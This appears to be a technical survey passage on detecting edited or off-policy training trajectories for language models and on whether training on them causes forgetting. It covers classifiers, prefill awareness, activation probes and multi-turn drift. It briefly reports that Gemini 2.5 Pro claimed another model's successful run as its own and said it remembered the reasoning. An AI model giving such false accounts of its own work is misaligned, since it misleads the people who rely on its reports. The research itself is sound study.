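Even if a detector identifies rewritten text perfectly and without shortcuts, training on that text may not do harm. Anyone can recognise Prasanna and colleagues' pirate-style answers, yet training on them did little damage. Detectable style does carry over into the trained model, but that doesn't mean the model has lost an ability. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model on responses from Llama and from Gemma, a classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time.

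Failure to detect a difference doesn't prove safety either. Suppose one edited trajectory in a hundred is wildly unlike the policy's text and the rest are typical rollouts. The total variation distance is then 0.01, and even the ideal classifier is only 50.5% accurate. If those few trajectories cause the damage, the test won't detect it. Reading the texts with the most extreme classifier scores would be more informative than looking at the average.

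### Asking the policy

A developer can also ask the policy whether it wrote a text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this for prefills, passages that someone else places in a model's turn so that the model continues as if it had written them. The paper defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own past output from text that someone has inserted or changed.

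A model might reject an inserted passage because it is harmful, without recognising that the passage is not its own. To avoid this confusion, Wang and colleagues built their main benchmark from 1,527 trivial choices, such as tea or coffee. They asked each model seven paraphrases of every question and kept only the questions on which it chose the same option every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test, with 346 to 673 questions each.

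They then inserted text that argued for one of the options. The insertion was either a piece of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, roughly the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier answer followed by the user's request for a final choice. In the main experiments, the tested model had written the insertion itself when instructed to argue for that option, so the text was off-policy even though it came from the same model.

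Wang and colleagues measured whether the model flagged the insertion and whether it reverted. To test flagging, they asked the model if any of its earlier text came from someone else, and it had to answer immediately, without reasoning. They counted the model as reverting if its final choice departed from the inserted position.

When the insertion opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35% of cases, depending on the type of insertion, and never flagged its own text, so its balanced accuracy was 55 to 68%. Four of the eight models flagged almost nothing. These rates are a poor measure of what the models could detect, because they depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a comparison of wordings, letting Opus 4.5 reason before it answered raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% to 96%. Leaving out the explanation that someone might have inserted text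 lowered its accuracy for every type of insertion.

### Flagging and reverting

Balanced accuracy at flagging barely correlated with the rate of reverting (0.08 over all models, types of insertion and directions of argument in the benchmark). In 28% of trials with inserted answer openings, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but went along with it. In 28% of trials with inserted earlier answers, it reverted to its own preference without flagging anything.

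The correlation is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because it compares average rates for only 48 combinations of model, insertion type and direction, not individual trials. Even if all 48 were independent, the data would be compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.35. The figures for inserted reasoning also suggest that flagging and reverting are connected in Opus 4.5. It reverted in about 68% of the trials that it flagged and 38% of those that it didn't. These percentages are calculated from the shares of all trials in which it reverted (48.6%), reverted without flagging (25%) and flagged without reverting (11%).

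Changing the inserted text gives better evidence that the two behaviours differ. Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the insertions while keeping the arguments the same. Separately, they varied whether the insertion agreed with the tested model's preference. The table gives the odds ratios from their regressions. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Flagging: another model's wording | Flagging: opposing preference | Reverting: another model's wording | Reverting: opposing preference |
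|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

For the Claude models, flagging an insertion depended mostly on wording, and reverting depended mostly on content. When a second analysis of Opus 4.5 accounted for differences between questions, the effect of wording on reverting fell to nearly zero. Wording had no measurable effect on how often Gemini 3 Flash flagged an insertion.

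A model may therefore return to its usual answer because it prefers that answer, so the return does not show that it recognised foreign text. Similarly, an edited trajectory can contain a statement the policy would seldom make, worded exactly as the policy would word it, and the flagging rate would mostly reflect the wording.

Wang and colleagues also had a judge model classify the reasons Opus 4.5 gave for flagging text. For inserted reasoning, 97% of the explanations cited an odd structure, chiefly a visible tag that marked the passage as reasoning. The tag was there because the tested interface offered no way to insert hidden reasoning. For inserted openings, 77% cited a mismatch in style and 57% cited claims to experiences or preferences the model does not have. For earlier answers, 69% cited style and 50% cited a contradiction with the later answer. These stated reasons may not be what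 caused the model's answers, but the rewording experiment independently supports the role of style.

### A controlled comparison of models

The preference benchmark cannot rank models fairly because different models produce different text. To allow a fair ranking, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from public datasets, each in 14 versions, for 2,772 items. In each item, one assistant turn was either the original or a replacement from another source. The tested model rated from 0 to 100 how likely this turn was to come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

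Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.80, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 0.34 and 0.43, below chance, so they tended to rate the replacements as less suspicious than the originals. This may be because the replacements came from newer assistants and so looked more like typical assistant writing to these models. These scores exclude replacements from unrelated conversations, which were very easy to spot.

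An AUROC of 0.80 is not a balanced accuracy of 0.80, so $2a - 1$ doesn't apply to it. If the total variation distance is $d$, no detector can have an AUROC above $1 - (1-d)^2/2$. Rearranging gives

$$d \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1 - \mathrm{AUROC})},$$

which is 0.37 for an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.6 for a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

The models judged whether the turn matched the others in the conversation, not whether they had written it, so the test does not measure self-recognition. It is a useful check on whether a new passage in an edited trajectory fits the text around it, but a trajectory that another model had rewritten throughout could pass.

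The models' ranking at detecting a foreign turn reversed when they had to locate the foreign text. When Wang and colleagues asked them to identify the replaced sentences, Opus 4.6 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.12, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.55. The replacement covered the whole turn, so marking every sentence would have been correct, and the scoring favoured models that marked many. We therefore can't conclude much from this result about whether a model could find one new sentence in an otherwise genuine turn.

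The models rarely commented on replacements unless someone asked. When Wang and colleagues told them to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. A developer can't infer from a normal continuation that the policy would accept the preceding text as its own.

### Success bias and hidden tags

A policy asked whether it wrote an agent trajectory can rely on shortcuts much like those of trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues had six models solve coding tasks, then asked each one whether it had written a given trajectory. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful trajectories as their own than failed ones, regardless of which model had written them. Gemini claimed one run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended in passing tests, and said it remembered the whole thinking process.

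A policy with this bias might classify the edited trajectory in the bug-fixing example as not its own because the trajectory reports less success than the original, even if the new sentence sounds natural.

Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every coding trajectory, including most of its own successful ones. A high rate of correct denials therefore can't be interpreted without a false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues also found that Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of invented trajectories that showed an agent misbehaving, but this result has the same limitation because there were no genuine trajectories of that kind for comparison.

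Logging software caused another error. The evaluation framework Inspect had stored internal identifiers with GPT-5.2's messages and, when it reloaded the transcripts, added them to the text as tags. The tags appeared in the raw requests to the model but not in the transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 cited them in some of its explanations. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding trajectories, it was 43% with the tags and 51% without them, but with only 47 trajectories in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

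The wording of the question mattered as much as any of these shortcuts. On the coding trajectories, Opus 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 54% with one wording and 86% with another, while Opus 4.5 ranged from 52% to 80%. The two models did best with different wordings. Because accuracy on the same trajectories varies this much with the wording, the policy's answer is a poor substitute for the log-probabilities that the same policy can compute. A developer who does ask the policy can interpret its answers only by comparing them with its answers to the same question about real rollouts.

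### Internal activations

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. To use one as a detector, a developer would run rollouts and edited trajectories through the policy, record the activations at chosen positions, and apply the two-sample test to them. The text determines the activations, so a probe with balanced accuracy $a$ also shows a distance of at least $2a - 1$ between the texts. A probe doesn't require the developer to word a question, but it can learn the same shortcuts as any other classifier. It also overfits easily. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any labelling of 4,000 texts perfectly, so testing on held-out tasks is essential.

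Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) offers evidence that activations carry relevant information, although it alters activations instead of training a probe on them. The experimenters showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically replied that it was an accident.

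The experimenters then repeated the exchange but added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations before the forced answer. They obtained the pattern by recording activations when someone asked the model about bread and subtracting the average for other words. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model called the answer an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect. The change was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it was strongest slightly over halfway through the network's layers.

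The timing suggests that the model's reply depends partly on what it had computed before the word appeared, not only on a fresh reading of the text. This doesn't require memory of the original run, because a standard language model's activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Processing the trajectory again therefore recreates the state just before an edit. That state determines the next-token probabilities, which a likelihood score also uses.

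The forced words were random, so they were much more out of place than most edits would be. In the bug-fixing example, a typical token in the edited sentence still has a probability of about 0.05. The experiment also measured how often a model disowned a word, so it gives no estimate of how accurately a probe on the model's activations could distinguish edited trajectories from genuine ones.

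## Single actions and whole trajectories in multi-turn tasks

Likelihood, centred scores and token weights all evaluate a piece of text given what comes before it. An agent's trajectory can look ordinary at every step by these measures even if the policy would almost never produce the whole trajectory. Suppose that at ten points in a task the policy picks between two commands and takes the first 80% of the time, but an editor changes the choice to the second every time. No single choice looks odd, because the policy takes the second command one time in five, but it would make all ten of these choices in only about one run in ten million.

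### State mismatch and action mismatch

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation in which an agent acts. For a language model, the state $s_i$ at turn $i$ is the whole record up to that turn, and the action $a_i$ is everything the model then writes. Action mismatch means that the policy and the editor would write different things in the same state. State mismatch means that they would reach different states. The log importance weight up to turn $k$ separates the two:

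$$\log w_{1:k} = \underbrace{\sum_{i<k} \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}}_{\text{state}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k \mid s_k)}}_{\text{action}}.$$

This sum is a cumulative log-likelihood ratio. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split token by token. The tokens of a given text can be generated in only one order, so the ratio for a state is the product of the ratios for the actions that led to it.

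They also plotted both ratios during GRPO training. The token ratios stayed fairly steady along the text, while the state ratio moved further and further from 1. Much of this drift occurs because the state ratio accumulates the mismatch from every earlier token. If token log-weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier table of effective sample sizes, the log of the state ratio averages −25 nats after 5,000 tokens, even though the mismatch per token never changes.

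Most training methods correct only the action part. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting error in the policy's expected reward:

$$\text{error} \le A_{\max}\, T^2\, \bar\kappa,$$

where $T$ is the number of positions, $\bar\kappa$ is the average over positions of the largest KL divergence between the two policies, and $A_{\max}$ is a limit on the size of the advantage. Doubling the length quadruples the bound.

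Imitation learning has a similar worst case, and an example shows where the square comes from. Suppose a model trained on an expert's trajectories makes a mistake with probability 0.02 at each of 30 turns. If each mistake leads to states that the training data never covered, and the model then goes wrong at every remaining turn, the expected number of bad turns can be as high as 0.02 × (30 + 29 + … + 1) = 9.3. If the model recovers immediately after each mistake, the expected number is 0.6.

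### An early edit in a tool-use trajectory

In an invented example, an agent investigates why a program prints the wrong time. In the original run, the agent opens a configuration file in its second turn, and the tool returns the file's contents. An editor who wants the agent to test before reading replaces that command with one that runs the tests, but changes nothing else in the run.

For each turn, the table gives the log-probability under the policy with the edited record as context, and under the process that wrote the turn. The editor wrote turn 2, and the policy wrote the other turns with the original record as context.

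| Turn | Policy, edited record | Process that wrote it | Log-ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the files | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Runs the tests (edited) | −6 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3. Reasons about "the file I just opened" | −42 | −30 | −12 | −14 |
| 4. Searches for code that uses the time zone | −26 | −25 | −1 | −15 |
| 5. Corrects the time zone | −40 | −40 | 0 | −15 |
| 6. Summarises, mentioning the file it opened first | −59 | −50 | −9 | −24 |

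Agents often run tests early, so the edited command is not unusual, and scoring only the edited span would miss the problem. Turn 5 is also exactly as likely as before, because the file's contents are still in the record and the fix follows from them. Its action ratio is 1, but its state has a weight of $e^{-15}$, or about 1 in 3 million. The drop in the kept continuation, $\Delta_c$, is 22 nats, mostly on the two turns that mention opening the file. If the agent wrote 600 tokens in all, the average log-ratio is only −0.04 nats per token.

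Even the running total understates how far the rewritten trajectory lies from the policy's distribution. The record now shows a test command returning the contents of a configuration file, which cannot happen. Tool output cancels out of an importance weight only when the environment produced it in response to the recorded command. Here it did not, so the true weight of every state after turn 2 is zero, and no score that masks tool output reflects this.

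The developer can find it by rerunning the commands and comparing the results with the recorded ones, or by scoring the tool output under the policy twice, once after the old command and once after the new one. Scoring takes less work. It uses only the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't treat the tool output as the policy's own writing. It works as long as the policy can roughly predict what a command returns.

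Replaying the run from turn 2 and letting the policy continue would correct the record. Every later ratio would then be 1, so the total would stay at −2.

### Ordinary actions in unusual trajectories

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by multi-turn reinforcement learning. Their action scores of 12.20 and 10.25 nats, reported in the section on likelihood, come from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with up to 50 turns. The score distributions for the trained agent and the base model overlapped substantially.

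They then added up the log-ratio between the trained model and the base model over whole trajectories, including the reasoning. The total was about 228 nats for the trained model's successful trajectories and 26 for the base model's. If the base model is the policy and the trained model is the editor, the log-weight of a typical successful trajectory from the editor is therefore around −228.

Length doesn't explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues paired trajectories from the two models that were on the same task and differed in token count by at most 10%. The trained model's total was higher by 185.9 nats over 193 pairs on Terminal-Bench, and by 805.8 nats over 283 pairs on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. Both 95% confidence intervals were above zero.

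The figure of 26 is odd, though, because this log-ratio, averaged over the base model's own samples, equals minus a KL divergence and so should not be positive. Zhu and colleagues plotted only successful trajectories, which training would have made more likely. They also sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9, which favours text to which a more confident model also assigns higher probability. Either the selection or the sampling could push the average above zero, and both probably inflate the 228 as well. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than either total.

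The action scores also leave out the reasoning, which the cumulative ratio includes. Some of the shift may therefore come from how the trained model reasons rather than from ordinary actions adding up. But small differences per token can still add up to a large total. Over 50 turns, 228 nats is 4.6 nats per turn, or about 0.015 nats per token if a turn has 300 tokens.

This large shift accompanied better performance. In identical states, the trained model had a better average action than the base model in fewer than half of them (46.8% on a multi-turn programming task and 42.8% on FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game). After an injected mistake, those shares rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Continuing from the same faulty states, the trained model succeeded 38.5% of the time on the programming task and 51.3% on FrozenLake, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the base model. A trajectory with a large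 cumulative ratio is one the policy would rarely produce, but it is not necessarily bad.

### Measuring drift with text embeddings

Cumulative ratios require probabilities from both models. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) partly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, and measured drift from the text alone. It compared Claude with two student models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had already been trained on Claude's trajectories.

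They chose 10 software bugs and sampled 50 rollouts from each model at temperature 0.1. At every turn they converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, using an embedding model that gives similar texts similar numbers. They then fitted Gaussian distributions to groups of 10 embeddings and computed the Fréchet distance between the student's and the expert's. For means $m_1, m_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, the squared distance is

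$$d^2 = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. The KL divergence between the Gaussians followed a similar pattern. Different groups of the expert's own rollouts stayed close to each other throughout, so the growth isn't just long runs naturally spreading out. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a post for the data company Scale AI, Lauffer adds that the 7B and 32B students diverged from the expert by very similar amounts.

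The Fréchet curve is more reliable than the KL curve. KL divides by the spread of the distributions, so it depends heavily on how varied the rollouts are, and sampling at temperature 0.1 makes them less varied. In one dimension, two Gaussians whose means are 1 apart have a KL of 0.5 if both have a standard deviation of 1, and of 50 if both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared Fréchet distance is 1 in both cases. The KL formula also needs the inverse of a covariance in 4,096 dimensions, which ten points can't determine, so the result depends on how the software approximates that inverse.

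Selection also affects late turns, because only unfinished runs reach them. If the student tends to get stuck in loops and the expert does not, the student's remaining runs at turn 40 differ in kind from the expert's, and some of the growth at late turns comes from this selection.

Embeddings have an advantage over likelihood because they cover the tool output. They work well for large differences, such as an agent that searches the wrong files for 20 turns. But in the time-zone example, the edit changes only one command in a long history, so the embedding would probably change very little.

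### Starting with the student and finishing with the expert

As a remedy, Lauffer and colleagues have the student begin a task and hand over to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert finishes the task without being told that another model wrote the earlier turns. They call the result an on-policy expert correction. They keep only the trajectories that pass the unit tests and train the student on the expert's part alone. The student produces the states before the switch, the expert produces the actions after it, and every tool result matches its command.

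They report relative gains over ordinary imitation learning of 14% for the 7B model and 13% for the 32B model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. At 32B, a model trained on 961 corrections and 961 full expert trajectories solved 23 more bugs (4.6 percentage points) than one trained on 2,000 expert trajectories. That difference would be about 1.5 standard errors if the two results were independent. A model trained on a larger mixture of 2,961 trajectories solved 40.0% of the bugs, compared with 36.0% for one trained on 3,000 expert trajectories, so the advantage appeared at two dataset sizes.

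The student's own turns were useful as context, but training on them hurt the 32B model. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained on those turns, the model's score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to the 31.2% it had before training, even though no text could be closer to the policy's own distribution. Part of the problem was repetition, such as reading one file in pieces over dozens of turns. Trajectories with such loops can still end in passing tests, and removing them (3.6% of trajectories) raised the score from 36.4% to 40.0%. Training on the student's turns made no difference for the 7B model.

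If state mismatch is the main problem, later handovers should help more, because the student has drifted further by then. Switching at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 gave 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The results rise in the expected order, but the highest and lowest differ by eight bugs out of 500.

### Which contexts the training targets should follow

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice more directly in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. DAgger, an older imitation-learning method, lets the student act, records what the teacher would have done in each state, and trains the student on the teacher's actions. In their version, the student and the teacher take turns at random, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified bugs that each trained student fixed.

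| Who acts before the target | Who supplies the target | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (SFT) | Teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student (on-policy distillation) | Student, with the teacher scoring each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher | Teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | Teacher | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The order is the same at both sizes. The researchers also measured the KL divergence from the 4B student to the teacher on states reached in the student's own rollouts. Under SFT, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixed turns, it stayed near 0.10. This measure is still an average over tokens, but because it uses the student's states, it can reveal a problem that an average over the teacher's trajectories would hide.

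Results also depend on how many steps the teacher takes from a student's state. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), going from one teacher step to three raised the score on the TB-Dev benchmark by 7.76 percentage points. Three steps came within 0.59 points of letting the teacher finish, at 21.6% lower teacher cost. A developer who replaces a single action may therefore get better results by also adding the teacher's next two actions.

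The student's states are not always the best ones to use. *LLM4Cov* (2026), on generating test benches, found that teacher actions from student states beat pure teacher trajectories while the teacher was much stronger, but that the student's own continuations became increasingly competitive as it caught up. Student states can also be unfamiliar to the teacher. *ADWIN* (2026) tracks the share of student rollouts in which every token so far is among the teacher's $k$ most likely, and that share falls sharply as the text gets longer. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes this as a two-sided shift, since a context should be both likely to occur for the student and one where the teacher's guidance is still good. The same applies to an editor model that has to repair the fortieth turn of a run it did not produce.

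Nie (2026) argues in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that where the training states come from can matter as much as the training signal. He trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and measured how much of its score on two unrelated tests it kept. He also measured how far its rollouts had moved from the base model's, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. He computed MMD on simple word features.

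| Training | Drift (MMD) | Share of unrelated scores kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.00956 | 100% |
| Deliberately harsh SFT | 0.01093 | 83% |
| Student states, harsh-SFT model as teacher | 0.01092 | 95% |
| Student states, mild-SFT model as teacher | 0.01470 | 98% |

The second and third rows have almost the same drift but very different losses, and the largest drift goes with a small loss. This is good evidence against relying on this drift score, but weaker evidence for Nie's explanation, because mild SFT used fixed, off-policy states and lost nothing. The harsh run's high learning rate and five passes over the data may account for much of the damage.

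### What a trajectory-level measure has to include

Averages over a trajectory can even move in the wrong direction. In *Knowing When to Teach* (2026), the geometric mean of the teacher-to-student likelihood ratios approached 1 as students' reasoning got longer, which looks like growing agreement, but the teacher became less able to reach the correct answer from the student's text. A model conditions on the preceding text, so it can assign high probability to the next token of a bad argument. The effect isn't universal, since in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) the teacher's perplexity on the student's tokens grew steadily along the trajectory.

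A trajectory-level measure should therefore record the running total of log-ratios at each turn, as well as the final sum. If the total falls to −15 partway through and later positive log-ratios bring it back to zero, the final sum suggests a perfect match, even though the model trained on several turns in states that the policy rarely reaches. Cai and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that correct only a whole-sequence average. The measure also has to include tool results, at least by checking that each command could have produced its result.

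Neither of these measures how often the policy reaches a particular kind of state, because any specific long history is improbable. The developer can estimate that frequency by sampling rollouts. In the time-zone example, the developer would count the rollouts in which the agent corrects the setting without having opened the file. If there are none in 200, the rate is probably below 1.5%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

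The last thing to measure is how the policy continues after the edit. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives one model a conversation that another model began, and compares the first model's score on the last turn with its score when it wrote the whole conversation itself. Some histories lower the score and others raise it. To test an edited trajectory in the same way, a developer can let the policy continue from just after the edit and from the same point in the original, then compare the success rates.

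## Does low likelihood predict loss of capability?

Likelihood scores would be most useful to a developer if they could predict in advance whether training on an edited text will make the policy lose existing abilities. Researchers call this loss forgetting, and they usually measure it by training a model on one task and testing it on others. Several such experiments link forgetting to tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. However, a study of training on other models' outputs found that perplexity was only weakly related to forgetting.

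### Leaving improbable tokens out of the loss

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B on reference answers to short Python problems or competition mathematics. They then tested each model on other tasks, including school mathematics, science questions and database queries. They compared training on every token with training that left out of the loss any token with a perplexity above 2.5 under the model before fine-tuning. The excluded tokens stayed in the context.

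The table gives average changes relative to the original scores, so −38% means that scores fell by 38% of their original values.

| Model and training task | Other tasks, all tokens | Other tasks, masked | Trained task, all tokens | Trained task, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Python | −38.2% | +0.4% | −21.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, mathematics | −36.7% | −2.9% | −22.8% | +7.8% |
| Llama, Python | −34.7% | −0.2% | −2.2% | +3.2% |
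| Llama, mathematics | −14.1% | −0.3% | −17.8% | +6.4% |

Masking prevented nearly all the forgetting. But ordinary SFT also made every model worse at the task it was trained on, so the baseline was unusually harmful. Much of the harm came from the learning rate. Wu and colleagues also trained on all the Python tokens with a learning rate 200 times lower. The text and its perplexity were the same, but the performance loss on other tasks fell from 34.7% to 1.6% for Llama and from 38.2% to 4.7% for Gemma.

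They also tested whether it matters which tokens the loss leaves out. These results are for Gemma on the Python problems.

| Tokens masked | Other tasks | Python problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −25.2% |
| A random quarter | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| The quarter with the lowest perplexity | −7.9% | −18.7% |
| The quarter with the highest perplexity | +0.4% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 (6% of tokens) | −2.9% | −11.4% |

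Masking a random quarter of the tokens removed more than three-quarters of the forgetting, so only the remaining eight or nine points depend on choosing improbable tokens. That effect is much smaller than the headline comparison suggests. The last row is better evidence that perplexity matters, because masking only the 6% of tokens with a probability below 0.001 worked better than masking a random 25%. Small differences on the trained task are less reliable, because different tables in the paper put the loss from ordinary SFT on the Python problems at 21.8%, 25.2% and 15.5%.

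Wu and colleagues tested whether masking helps only because it makes the model change less. They used weight decay and dropout to restrain ordinary SFT until its weights moved about as far as they did with masking. Llama's scores on other tasks still fell by 11.2%, whereas with masking they rose by 1.9%. Noise of a few points seems likely, but the gap is probably too large to be noise. In another run, a KL penalty held the weights so close to their starting values that the recorded change was zero, yet the score on the trained task rose by 2.2%.

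Their Llama results also let us compare sources of training text. Besides the reference answers, they trained the model on its own correct answers and on reference answers it had rephrased.

| Training answers | Average perplexity | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, Python | 1.16 | +3.1% |
| Own answers, mathematics | 1.34 | +0.3% |
| Rephrased, Python | 1.69 | −5.3% |
| Rephrased, mathematics | 2.11 | −1.1% |
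| Reference, mathematics | 2.45 | −14.1% |
| Reference, Python | 4.83 | −34.7% |

With one exception, higher perplexity is associated with more forgetting. The relationship isn't smooth, since the two kinds of mathematics answers in the middle of the table have similar perplexities but very different amounts of forgetting. The sources also differ in style and length, so perplexity may be a proxy for something else.

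### The model's own reasoning and GPT-4o's

Zhang, Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison with reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with three kinds of target: reasoning by GPT-4o, the final answer alone, and rollouts from a copy of the model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning.

| Training targets | New mathematics task | School mathematics | Instruction following |
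|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 | 90.1 | 80.6 |
| Rollouts from the trained copy | 53.4 | 90.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning | 45.0 | 85.8 | 64.4 |
| Final answers only | 30.3 | 21.8 | 57.2 |

GPT-4o's reasoning had higher perplexity under the original model than the copy's rollouts did, and training on it caused more forgetting. The same pattern appeared when a vision model of the same size learned to solve jigsaw puzzles. Puzzle accuracy was similar after training on the copy's rollouts (81%) and on GPT-4o's reasoning (78%), but the model's score at locating objects in pictures fell from 90.0 to 81.4 with the rollouts and to 52.5 with GPT-4o's reasoning.

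Perplexity does not explain why bare answers did the most damage. Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute this to interference between the new task and old ones. If a model takes one small training step on a text $x_u$ with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of another text $x_v$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_v) \approx \eta\, \nabla \log \pi(x_v) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(x_u).$$

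The effect is large when both texts depend on the same parameters. Puzzle answers are lists of numbers in brackets, much like the coordinates the vision model uses to locate objects. After training on bare answers, the model often replied to questions about an object's location with a plain list of numbers instead of the expected format. Estimated interference was much larger for bare answers than for either kind of reasoning.

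They also use the formula to explain why low perplexity might protect old abilities. Swapping $x_u$ and $x_v$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so if learning an old task made a rollout more probable, training on that rollout should support the old task. But a rollout can be probable for reasons unrelated to the old ability, so the argument makes the result plausible without proving it. The size of the interference did not reliably predict forgetting either. In the 3-billion-parameter vision model, GPT-4o's reasoning generally had less estimated interference than the copy's rollouts but caused more forgetting.

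One of their experiments comes close to training on edited trajectories. They stopped reinforcement learning after one pass through the puzzles, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of them, and attached the correct answers to the reasoning it had written. SFT on this data taught the puzzles about as well as SFT on the successful rollouts and affected old abilities similarly. Most of the correct answers were presumably improbable, because the reasoning before them had led to different ones. A short improbable ending therefore did little extra damage when the model had written the rest.

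### Confident conflicts

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that forgetting comes mainly from "confident conflicts", their term for low-probability tokens at low-entropy positions. In the earlier examples, the wrong bracket is a confident conflict, while the test user's name is not, although both have a probability of 0.01.

In a pilot experiment, they masked the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and this nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. Their main method keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by the maximum, $\ln 20$. The name would get a weight of 1 and the bracket about 0.02.

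They trained three models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table gives the average score on three general tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution. It includes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which weights each token by its probability.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | Entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
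| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

Entropy weighting reduced forgetting in every model and kept the average mathematics score within one point of SFT's. With DFT, two of the three models forgot more than with SFT, and all three learned less mathematics. Suppressing improbable tokens regardless of entropy therefore did not reliably reduce forgetting, which supports the distinction between uncertainty and conflict.

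The averages hide differences between benchmarks. Most of the SFT loss in the 4-billion-parameter model came from pronoun resolution, where its score fell from 85.2 to 74.5. In the 32-billion-parameter model, that score rose and the knowledge score fell by 7.2 points. Diao and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its average over all the benchmarks, including the general ones, so the table probably understates the forgetting a developer would see when choosing checkpoints for mathematics alone.

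Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who built their theory on the centred log-likelihood, found a smaller benefit from entropy weighting when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model's average on two general reasoning tests fell from 61.8 to 59.9 with SFT and to 60.2 with entropy weighting. They tuned the learning rate for each method, while Diao and colleagues used the same settings for all methods. This could explain some of the disagreement, but the data and tests also differed.

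Diao and colleagues explain the damage by saying that confident conflicts produce very large gradients. At the output of the network, this can't be the whole explanation. For a target token $y$ with probability $p$, the length of the gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\sqrt{(1-p)^2 + \sum_{v \neq y} \pi(v)^2}.$$

This is about 1.0 for the name and 1.4 for the bracket. For targets of equal probability, the ratio cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$. The direction of the update may matter more than its size, because training on the wrong bracket mostly lowers the probability of one token that the policy reasonably rated as likely.

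### A threshold on centred scores

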